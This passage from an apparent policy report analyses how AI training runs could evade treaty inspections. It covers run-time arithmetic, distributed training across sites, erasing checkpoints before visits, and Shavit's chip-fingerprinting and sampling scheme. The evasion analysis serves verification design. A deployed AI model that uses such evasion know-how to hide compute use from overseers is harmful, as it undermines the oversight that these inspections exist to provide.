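The same calculation gives 22 hours for 10^24 FLOP, about 69 hours for 10^25, 9 days for 10^26 and 28 days for 10^27. The 10^25 figure is almost exactly the time 100,000 H100-equivalents would take at 40% utilization, so the estimate of 6.9 hours for a million H100-equivalents is too optimistic.

Larger clusters still shorten a run beyond this point, but by less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, as long as network capacity is the bottleneck. Ten times as many chips would then train a model about five times as fast. A million H100-equivalents would take 12 to 15 hours to perform 10^25 FLOP, and Colossus 2 would take about three days instead of two to perform 10^26 FLOP.

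These estimates are quite uncertain because so many quantities enter the formula squared. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider parts of their analysis accurate only to within a factor of 10 to 100 in FLOP, or about 3 to 10 in time. They put the three-month limit at about 10^30 FLOP for clusters that use specialized high-bandwidth links between servers, which already existed in 2024. Such links would shorten the efficient run times tenfold, and nearly every entry in the table longer than about six hours would stand.

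The difference between the estimates matters little for inspections. A run of 10^25 FLOP might take a large site seven hours or two days. Either would fit easily between monthly visits, and even between weekly ones if cleanup takes no more than about five days. The limits would make runs too long to fit between monthly visits only at around 10^27 FLOP and above, and only on the less favorable assumptions about networks.

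### Measured training speeds

The best public measurements of training speed come from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that the industry consortium MLCommons runs. The benchmarks measure how quickly a system can train a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page. Chip makers and cloud companies submit the results. In the latest round, from November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported that 1,024 of its new Vera Rubin chips completed the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark in 4.14 minutes. The same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes. In June, NVIDIA reported 7.07 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 of its GB200 chips.

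These benchmarks cover only a tiny part of a full run. Cottier and Bye rate this generation of Nvidia chips at about 2.5 H100s each. Even at peak speed, the GB200 cluster could have performed at most

8,192 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 424 ≈ 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP

in those seven minutes. That is about 0.02% of what Meta used to train the model. At 40% utilization, the whole run would take this cluster about 54 days.

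The benchmarks are more useful as evidence of how speed grows with the number of chips. When Nvidia went from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin chips on the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, it kept over 97% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. Scaling to larger clusters was less efficient. On the same benchmark, 1,024 GB300s took 8.03 minutes in November and 8,192 took 2.02 minutes in June, so eight times as many chips were only about four times as fast. The cube-root rule predicts a fourfold speedup, though the match may be a coincidence. The two results come from different rounds, so improvements in software may account for some of the difference.

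Depending on the benchmark, each Vera Rubin chip trained 1.4 to 2 times as fast as a GB300. An operator who replaced a hall's GB300s with Vera Rubin chips could therefore cut run time by up to half without changing the chip count, so inspectors need to record each chip's type as well as the total number.

### Better algorithms shorten runs too

Run time also falls because better algorithms need less computation for the same ability. Epoch AI estimates that this progress is threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 90 days to train today would take 30 days on the same chips in one year and 10 days in two. Epoch's range is twofold to sixfold a year, which would shorten the 90 days to between 45 and 15 after one year.

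Llama 3.1 405B illustrates the cumulative effect. At threefold progress a year, a developer in November 2026 could match that model with about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta used. On Meta's original cluster, at the same pace, the run would take six days instead of 78. Monthly visits would have caught the run in 2024 but could miss its equivalent now.

Growth in clusters multiplies this effect. A doubling every seven months makes the largest site about 3.3 times as powerful each year. Combined with threefold annual progress in algorithms, this cuts the time the leading site needs to reach a given ability about tenfold a year, so a 90-day run becomes a 9-day run. A treaty could not keep up with that for long by sending inspectors more often, but it would also try to slow both trends. If software efficiency grew by only 50% a year, as Rahman assumes under the agreement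 Scher and colleagues propose, and clusters stayed the same, the 90-day run would still take 60 days a year later.

Progress in algorithms doesn't change how long it takes to reach a fixed limit in FLOP. But if governments cut a limit of 10^24 FLOP to a third of its level each year to keep up with that progress, the shortest run that would break the limit on 10,000 H100-equivalents falls from 2.9 days to about 23 hours after the first year and under 8 hours after the second.

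An operator may not need to pretrain a model at all. It can instead train an existing model further, which takes far less computation if the aim is to add a particular skill rather than general knowledge. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 this way from DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) therefore counts the two as one model, but acknowledges that some of the many variants developers make by post-training could be significant in their own right.

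Scher and colleagues set a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. At 40% utilization, Horinger would reach that limit in 51 minutes and 10,000 H100-equivalents in 6.9 hours. Reinforcement learning usually takes longer than these figures suggest, because the model generates its attempts one token at a time. Beam's reinforcement learning run took about four weeks, so inspectors can't assume that every violation of the lower limit will be over in an hour.

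### What if most of the cluster has to keep working?

A government couldn't secretly take over a site like Colossus 2, because the site's customers would lose service and would probably say so publicly within minutes. The run times for whole sites are therefore less realistic than they look, and it's more informative to ask what an operator could do with a small part of a site.

Take a tenth of Colossus 2, or 147,500 H100-equivalents. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes

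10^26 ÷ (147,500 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.7 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 20 days

This is ten times as long as the formula gives for the whole site. The actual slowdown is smaller, because a run on fewer chips loses less time to communication. If the whole site would take about three days in practice, as the model by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph implies, a tenth of it would take six to seven times as long. With five days for cleanup, the run still fits between monthly visits. A tenth of Horinger would need 3.6 days for 10^24 FLOP and 36 days for 10^25.

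The missing tenth might go unnoticed. Epoch AI reports that data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because some chips are idle or under maintenance. A site that went from its normal 65% to 75% would still be within that range. Estimates from satellite images are typically off by a factor of up to 1.4, which is far too coarse to reveal the change. A power meter at the site could show it quite clearly if there were readings from earlier months to compare against, but it could not show what the chips were computing.

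The objection is strongest for high limits. To perform 10^27 FLOP in 85 days, an operator would need about 340,000 H100-equivalents, almost a quarter of Colossus 2 and more than four times all of Horinger. There are few sites where an operator could spare that many chips without disrupting other work. To perform 10^24 FLOP in the same time, an operator would need only about 340 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of Horinger.

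## Training spread over several sites

A company can link a few large, declared data centers to train one model. An operator could also spread a training run over many sites that are each too small to need registration.

### Large sites that work as one

Some frontier developers already link large sites. Microsoft has connected data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, by a fast fiber-optic network, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager at the company calls this "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft also uses the network to assign other work, such as fine-tuning, to whichever site has room, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). A fast link between two data centers is therefore weak evidence that they are training a model together.

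Distance between sites slows training only slightly if the link is good. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in one data center, then on about 1,500 chips in each of two data centers 1,000 km apart. The second setup ran at over 96% of the speed of the first. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, as summarized by Rahman, gives the example of a much larger network, with 4,800 km of cable connecting 23 large data centers that together draw 10 gigawatts.

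### Training with little communication

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step so that all copies of the model stay identical. A normal internet connection is far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

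Low-communication training makes these exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps, and then the sites average their copies. If they do this every 100 steps, they exchange about a hundredth as much data. Rahman traces the method to Sebastian Stich's 2019 paper on local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a model's parameters).

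Suppose M sites start from the same parameters θ, and after their separate steps they hold θ₁ to θ_M. The average change is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M

Subtracting Δ from θ gives the plain average of the copies. DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead treats Δ as the direction for one large training step. It also adds momentum, so each large step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. DiLoCo produced much better models than plain averaging and let sites train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In 2025, Streaming DiLoCo spread out the traffic by sending different parts of the model at different times while training continued.

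The sites still had to keep pace with one another, so a failure at one could hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) describes a method that removes this requirement. A central program waits until a minimum number of sites have reported, merges their updates and sends the result back. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that drops out gets the current parameters when it returns.

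Google DeepMind (2026) presents dividing chips into independent groups as a way to train across data centers in different parts of the world. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, the chips spent 40% of their time on useful work as a single group, 80% as eight groups and 86% as 16. The physical experiments used only around a thousand chips, but the models were about as good as those from ordinary training.

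### The largest published runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. The training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. On average, 17 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing roughly 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a much smaller model.

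Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. The result is respectable, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls Covenant-72B "a bit old fashioned" for 2026.

The run's settings also give an estimate of how long it took. In each round, every participant did 30 steps with 192 texts of 2,048 tokens:

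16.9 × 30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 2.0 × 10^8 tokens per round

1.1 × 10^12 ÷ (2.0 × 10^8) × 21.2 minutes ≈ 81 days

This assumes no breaks between rounds. A data center with 10,000 H100s could do the same computation in about 33 hours at 40% utilization. Covenant-72B's training was slow mainly because it used only about 135 chips at a time, and the internet connections made little difference.

Two more recent runs used less computation than Covenant. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a 100-billion-parameter model, but the run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. That is about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a 700th of Covenant's total. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, using about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The run lasted 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and continued while machines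 joined 669 times and left 607 times.

### What this does to run time

For a distributed run, the run-time formula needs one more factor:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization × efficiency)

Efficiency here means the speed of a distributed run as a share of the speed the same chips would reach at one site. At 50% efficiency, a run takes twice as long, or the operator needs twice as many chips to finish in the same time. Measured values are higher. NVIDIA's two data centers reached 96%, Cruz reports about 65% during training, and Avraham and colleagues report 63%.

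Distribution can also make the model worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, the factor would be about six. An operator who wants a particular level of ability has to train longer to make up for this loss. The loss doesn't delay a violation, though, because the treaty limit applies to the number of operations, however much the model learns from them.

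With a fixed number of chips, spreading training over several sites helps the inspectors because it makes the run longer. A run that takes 50 days at one site, plus five days of cleanup, fits between visits 60 days apart. Spread over several sites at 50% efficiency, the same run takes 100 days, which is too long to fit even between quarterly visits.

Operators usually link sites to get more chips, though, and then the run can become shorter. Several equal sites finish sooner than one if their number multiplied by the efficiency is greater than 1. Huawei's site at Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, would need 36 days for 10^26 FLOP. Two other Chinese data centers are probably about as large. If all three worked on the run at 50% efficiency, it would take

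10^26 ÷ (3 × 81,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 2.1 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 24 days

Including five days of cleanup, Horinger alone would need 41 days, so monthly visits would catch the run. The three sites together would need 29 days, just short enough to fit between visits. At NVIDIA's 96%, the training would take only 12 days. These figures again assume, unrealistically, that the run gets every chip. Still, a treaty that bases visit intervals on capacity should add up the capacity of linked sites, or operators could avoid frequent visits by building several medium-sized data centers.

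### Inspecting linked sites

A joint run gives inspectors more places to find evidence. With DiLoCo, every site has a complete copy of the model and its own logs, and the chips there draw power throughout the run. The operator has to clean up every site before the next visit to any of them, and one forgotten checkpoint could expose the whole run. A system like Agora leaves less evidence at each site, because each machine holds only one part of the model.

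Spreading a training run over several sites also shortens the interval between inspections of that run. If inspectors visit each of three linked sites every 30 days but on different dates, they arrive at one of them every ten days on average.

If a training run can survive the loss of a site, visiting sites on different dates lets the operator continue the run elsewhere, knowing where the inspectors are. Simultaneous visits avoid this. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across a suspected network for the same reason, and the argument applies equally to declared sites.

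Inspectors could also cap the traffic between machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two machines with two chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while serving a model to users took less than 1 megabyte per second once the model had loaded. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would therefore allow normal service but make ordinary training impractically slow. With DiLoCo and 500 steps between exchanges, total training traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take about 28 hours to send under the cap.

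They conclude that the cap withstands basic attempts to get around it, including the use of DiLoCo. But the test was very small, and they consider further progress in low-communication training the main threat to the method.

### Small undeclared sites

Sites below the registration threshold have no scheduled inspections, so inspectors first have to find them. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids combining such sites for a large run, because it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. But inspectors can apply this rule only to chips they have found, a problem that MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges. Rahman finds that an operator with enough dispersed hardware could exceed every compute threshold proposed or enacted so far.

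The main uncertainty is whether the method works at that scale. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of its kind, used roughly a hundredth of the computation of the runs that Rahman considers feasible. The estimates of lost efficiency come from even smaller experiments, with at most 16 billion parameters per model and 16 copies. Rahman extrapolates from these to runs with up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the general finding robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

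How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. A run of 10^24 FLOP is only about twice the size of Covenant-72B, so concluding that one is possible takes little extrapolation. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times the size of Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B also doesn't quite show what small sites can do, because each participant had roughly 20 H100-equivalents or more and would have had to register under the draft. The machines in the Agora run were far smaller, but that run reached less than 3% of a 10^24 FLOP limit.

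The gap in scale may not last long. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would grow another hundredfold in about a year and a half. Epoch AI doubts that the volunteer networks and small companies behind these runs can gather enough chips to catch up with the frontier this decade. A government could more easily afford the chips, but under a treaty it would have to obtain them without other governments noticing.

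Run time still matters at undeclared sites. If the risk of discovery is again 5% a month, a six-month run has a 74% chance of staying secret. If low efficiency doubles the run's length, the chance falls to 54%, not counting any extra risk from having many sites.

### Finding the sites

Rahman assesses six countermeasures and recommends four of them:

| Countermeasure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against states |
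|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | high | medium |
| Whistleblower programs | high | low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | medium | medium |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium |

None of them rates "high" against a state, the most worrying kind of violator for a treaty. Rahman expects them to work only in combination with each other and with ordinary intelligence work. He rejects caps on internet speed and monitoring of internet traffic as too easy for a determined state to get around.

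A chip registry records who owns each chip and every transfer. This is particularly useful here because distributed training is less efficient and so needs more chips, which would leave more of them unaccounted for. Location verification would add a physical check. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within 150 km of the server. Existing chips lack this function, and many can't get it through an update. For those, MIRI's proposal relies on governments to locate most of the world's AI chips when the agreement takes effect.

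The original draft defined a cluster only by its computing speed, but memory determines how large a model a site can hold. MIRI now wants registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. It estimates that this limit would force a violator to use five times as many sites. Ordinary research workstations would remain exempt.

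More sites also mean more people who could report the operation, since technicians have to install and maintain the machines. Rahman models a reward program on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill to create a similar program for illegal chip exports. The rating against states is low because insiders who work for a foreign government are hard to reach and protect.

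Challenge inspections depend on these other measures to identify a suspicious address. Finding one site may expose others, because its equipment can contain evidence of what it was connected to. But if each address counts separately towards the draft's limit of 20 inspections a year, visiting ten suspected sites simultaneously would use half the annual limit. It would be better for negotiators to count a coordinated operation as one inspection.

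## What can be erased before the next visit, and what remains

The examples so far have allowed five days for cleanup, which was only a round number. A well-organized operator would probably need less time, judging by the amount of data a run leaves behind.

Most of the data is probably in the checkpoints. Besides the model's parameters, a checkpoint contains the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that decides how far to adjust each parameter. Training usually works with parameters at 16-bit precision, which take up 2 bytes each. According to *TierCheck* (2026), the optimizer adds a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages, which together take 12 bytes. That makes 14, and with a small allowance for everything else, 16 bytes per parameter is a convenient figure. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters then takes up

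10^12 × 16 = 1.6 × 10^13 bytes = 16 terabytes (TB)

One server can write that much in about 20 minutes. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes the training of a smaller model, during which a single server saved each 923-gigabyte checkpoint to its own drives in about 70 seconds, or roughly 13 gigabytes per second.

A long run can produce many checkpoints, though. If it saves one every hour for 60 days and the operator keeps them all, the 1,440 checkpoints take up about 23,000 TB. A hundred servers of that speed could overwrite them all once in five hours, and ten could do it in two days. The training text adds little, since at four bytes per token, Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens would take up about 95 TB, as much as six of these checkpoints.

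Shared storage may well be slower than a server's own drives. But overwriting data shouldn't take much longer than writing it did, and the operator wrote all of it during the run. If the storage system spent 5% of a 60-day run writing checkpoints, overwriting them would take about three days.

Official guidance gives much shorter times for some equipment. In a July draft of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) revised *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) write that erasing the key on a drive that encrypts its contents typically takes a fraction of a second. Other methods take longer as drives get larger. The final version, published in September (NIST, 2025), kept and expanded the advice on encrypted drives but referred readers to outside standards for the other methods.

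The erasure itself may therefore take very little time, and people will probably spend longer finding every copy. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organization knows where its sensitive information is, and warn that an organization that doesn't will probably lose control of some of that information. They also recommend checking the result and repeating the process if it failed. On a cluster with thousands of servers, backups and monitoring systems, finding the copies and checking the result could easily take longer than the erasure.

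Cleanup therefore probably adds hours or days to a run, but not weeks. For runs of a month or more, it hardly matters whether cleanup takes one day or five. One exception is the longer estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, 87 days, which fits between quarterly visits only with the shorter cleanup. The difference matters more when visits are frequent. With weekly inspections, increasing cleanup from one day to five cuts the time left for training from six days to two. Cleanup time also matters for the notice period, because a day's warning is enough for an operator that can clean up in a few hours.

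### The finished model

An operator that erases everything else still has to keep the model, since the purpose of the run was to produce it. At 2 bytes each, a trillion parameters take up only 2 TB, which fits on a single drive and can be sent over a 100-gigabit-per-second network link in under three minutes. Inspectors who search for the file are therefore unlikely to find it.

An operator that pauses a run during a visit has to keep more than the model's weights. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains that training can't resume properly without the optimizer state, which makes up most of a checkpoint. For a trillion-parameter model, the operator would have to hide about 14 TB instead of 2 TB for the weights alone, which is still not much data.

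### Who controls the evidence

The operator can erase only what it controls, mainly checkpoints, logs, code and training data. Utilities keep their own electricity records, suppliers know what they delivered, and satellites may have photographed the site between visits. The people who worked on the run also remember it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower programs and interviews as relatively simple to set up, but their success depends on how many people were involved and how loyal they are. Instruments that inspectors trust may also have recorded the run in a form the operator can't alter undetected.

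Of these sources, only witnesses and trusted instruments could reveal what the data center was computing. Inspectors need a record from the chips or the equipment around them if they want evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

### Fingerprints on the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a record of this kind. It relies on large models being too big to fit in one chip's memory. During training, each chip holds a piece of the model and updates it at every step, so a copy of one chip's memory from a random moment would contain part of whatever model the chip was training.

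In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) takes such snapshots at random moments, so that the operator can't prepare for them. It briefly freezes the chip, copies the piece of the model to the operator's own storage and computes a hash of it, which is a short string that a standard formula derives from a file. In practice, no other file produces the same hash, so it serves as a fingerprint of the model, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The hash stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the inspectors trust.

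The operator has to keep a transcript of every training run, including the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors only hashes of this material, which protects its trade secrets.

The inspectors then draw a random sample from a register of all the operator's chips. They examine these chips in the data center or have them sent to a neutral site. For each chip, they check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. The operator must then provide a transcript that accounts for every fingerprint the inspectors find.

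To check a transcript, the two sides use a small, isolated cluster that both trust. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they repeat only parts of it. They load a checkpoint, train for a set number of steps on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two should be close but not identical, because small hardware effects make even identical runs drift apart. The result should also match the piece of the model that was fingerprinted. If everything fits, the inspectors can work out how large the run was and whether it broke the rules.

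Under this system, deleting files no longer protects the operator, because it needs its checkpoints to account for the fingerprints that remain on its chips. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as auditors do in finance.

### How many chips to examine

Inspectors need to find only one fingerprint from the forbidden run. Shavit's equation gives the number of chips they have to examine in each monitoring period:

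s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × T_m ÷ T

where q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the number of chips that inspectors examine per monitoring period.
- p is the probability with which they want to catch the run.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform per day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
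- C is the total number of chips the operator owns.
- f is the average number of fingerprints that a chip saves per day.
- T_m is the length of a monitoring period in days.

Shavit writes this as a single formula, but here q is separated out as the chance that one randomly drawn chip provides evidence. It is the product of two probabilities. The first is the chance that the drawn chip took part in the run, which is the number of chips needed for a run of H FLOP in T days, H ÷ (a × T), divided by C. The second is the chance that a participating chip has saved at least one fingerprint in a monitoring period. If each draw succeeds with probability q, then n draws all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting that probability equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives the ratio of logarithms. The run spans T ÷ T_m monitoring periods, so inspectors can divide the draws among them.

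Take a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP by an operator with 100,000 H100s. At peak speed, an H100 performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP per day, so the run takes 1.47 million chip-days, or 4,027 chips for a year. That is about 4% of the operator's chips. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95% of the participating chips will have at least one after 30 days. So q is about 0.038, and for a 90% chance of detection the inspectors need

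ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0383) ≈ 59.0

draws. Rounded up, that is 60 chips a year, or about five a month. Shavit calculates the number for several runs, some past and some hypothetical:

| Size of the run (FLOP) | H100-days | Chips per year if the operator has 1,000 | … if it has 100,000 | … if it has 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 29,600 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
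| 9.9 × 10^24 | 115,000 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 1.47 million | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | 150 million | – | – | 58 |

All of these figures are for a year-long run and 30-day monitoring periods. (Shavit's caption gives T as 30 days, but the numbers come out only with T = 365 and T_m = 30.)

The sample grows as the run gets smaller relative to the operator's stock of chips. For a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the same calculation gives a sample of about 7,600 chips a year from a stock of 100,000, or about 760,000 a year from a stock of 10 million.

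Shavit expects one inspector to examine at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 in 2021. But 10 million chips is now too low, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If all of those were three times as fast as an H100, the same task would take about 470 inspectors.

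A fingerprint from before the run passed the limit does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped in time. Only computation beyond the limit produces incriminating fingerprints, so H in the equation stands for that part of the run. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. Inspectors who want to catch smaller violations can set H lower and examine more chips.

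### Why a faster run doesn't escape

An operator that expects periodic visits would hardly train for a year. Suppose it owns a million H100s and uses all of them at peak speed. The run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP still takes 1.47 million chip-days, so it's over in 1.47 days. Most chips save no fingerprint in such a short time. For each chip, the chance of saving at least one is

1 − e^(−0.1 × 1.47) ≈ 0.137

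This leaves about 137,000 chips with a fingerprint. An inspector who draws a chip at random hits one of them 13.7% of the time, and for a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors need

ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.137) ≈ 15.7

draws, or 16 chips. They can make those draws weeks after the run has ended and the operator has erased its files. If chips saved a fingerprint every day instead of every ten days, two draws would be enough.

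Compressing the run hardly helps the operator, because the number of chip-days and the expected number of fingerprints stay the same. At one fingerprint per ten chip-days, 1.47 million chip-days produce about 147,000 fingerprints, whether the operator uses a million chips for a day and a half or 4,027 chips for a year. In the year-long run, each chip ends up with about 36 fingerprints, although one would be enough to expose it. The short run spreads nearly all its fingerprints over different chips, so inspectors who draw chips at random are far more likely to find one.

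Shavit proves this in general. For a run of t days, the chance that one draw provides evidence is

H ÷ (a × C) × (1 − e^(−f × t)) ÷ t

This expression decreases as t increases, so an operator that uses more chips for less time can only raise its risk of being caught.

The same calculation applies to the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run on a tenth of Colossus 2, which would take about 20 days at 40% utilization. By the end, about 86% of the chips used would have a fingerprint, or 8.6% of all the chips at the site. Examining only 26 chips would give a 90% chance of finding at least one with a fingerprint, even though the site has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s.

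If anything, a slower run is harder to detect. Suppose Huawei's site at Horinger performs 10^24 FLOP more than the treaty allows. If the operator uses the whole site, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, this takes 8.6 hours, and inspectors who visit afterwards have to examine 65 chips for a 90% chance of detecting it. If the operator instead uses 340 H100-equivalents for 85 days, every participating chip will almost certainly have a fingerprint, but so few chips take part that the inspectors have to examine about 550 of the site's chips for the same chance of detection.

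Shavit also considers this strategy and finds that it helps little over several monitoring periods. Even running 100 times as long on a hundredth of the chips reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%, because the inspectors draw a new sample in every period. But an operator that finishes between two inspections faces only one sample, so the inspectors should make each sample large enough to catch the slowest run that fits between visits.

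### What the design depends on

The arithmetic is sound if the fingerprints are genuine and the register of chips is complete. Both are hard to guarantee against a government.

The firmware has to take the snapshots correctly, so chips must accept only firmware with a valid signature from the manufacturer. Shavit acknowledges that an attacker with unlimited physical access can probably defeat such protections, so inspectors have to examine the chips in person. Most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that are very difficult to hide, particularly if it sits in tamper-evident packaging. Signs of tampering would themselves be evidence of cheating.

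It's harder to deal with a manufacturer that works with the government under inspection. Horinger runs on Huawei chips, so American inspectors would have to trust firmware that Huawei wrote and signed. Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with Nvidia. Shavit suggests open designs for the security components, which each side could check for hidden functions. But a chip may differ from its published design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

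Many chips now in use would predate any such system. In 2023, Shavit wrote that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that some might be impossible to upgrade or even find. The stock is now much larger. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its estimate to the companies that own them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Inspectors who sample chips from a register will miss any that aren't on it, however large the sample.

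AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell it apart from training. Until there is one, some chips would have to be exempt from fingerprinting. This exemption matters more if the treaty's limit is low. Exempting 1% of Colossus 2 would leave out about 14,750 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, these could perform 10^24 FLOP in two days, but would need more than six months to perform 10^26.

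A government could also have several companies each contribute a small share of their chips to one run. Shavit proposes treating the companies as a single operator and sampling from their combined stock. This works for any number of sites, but it increases C and therefore the sample size.

Inspectors also need a reliable way to check transcripts. An operator might construct a false one that leads to the right fingerprint but describes a smaller or different run. Researchers have found ways to deceive earlier checks of this kind, which developers had proposed for proving that a model was theirs. Forgery is harder to prevent in Shavit's version, because the operator knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run. It might help to make operators commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what the fingerprints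 will be. But in reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data during the run, so the operator can't commit to that data in advance.

Shavit's inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, so the operator would have to submit its transcript without knowing them. That might deter a cautious government, but it is weaker than a proof. Shavit describes the design as a set of open problems that, if solved, would make such a system possible.

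### How close it is to use

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, classifies proof of training, including Shavit's proposal, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Some components exist, such as the firmware signature check that Nvidia's H100 runs when it starts. But these protections were developed for commercial customers, and under a treaty they would have to withstand a government with physical access to the chips.

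New hardware would also take years to spread. The same paper cites an estimate that a related mechanism, which counts a chip's operations, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to be in enough chips. If Shavit's fingerprints took as long and manufacturers began now, the system would be ready for wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reached a similar conclusion in 2025. It says that, of the options it considers, security features in chips could reveal the most about how operators use the chips. But it also says governments could probably get around both these features and external monitoring devices until research advances substantially.

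Adding a device to existing chips may be faster than replacing them. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that would sit next to an AI chip and could save snapshots of the chip's memory. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in use. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed such devices as requiring research, and quoted their designers as expecting that strong physical security could take several years. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still considered it an open question whether external methods could cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

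Cankaya and colleagues propose to record what leaves the data center instead of what happens on each chip. Their devices would sit on every cable between the data center and the outside world and compute hashes of all the traffic, which the operator would have to store. Inspectors could later pick any hash and demand the matching data. A secure facility would check the data without showing it to the inspectors. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would reveal this with 96% probability.

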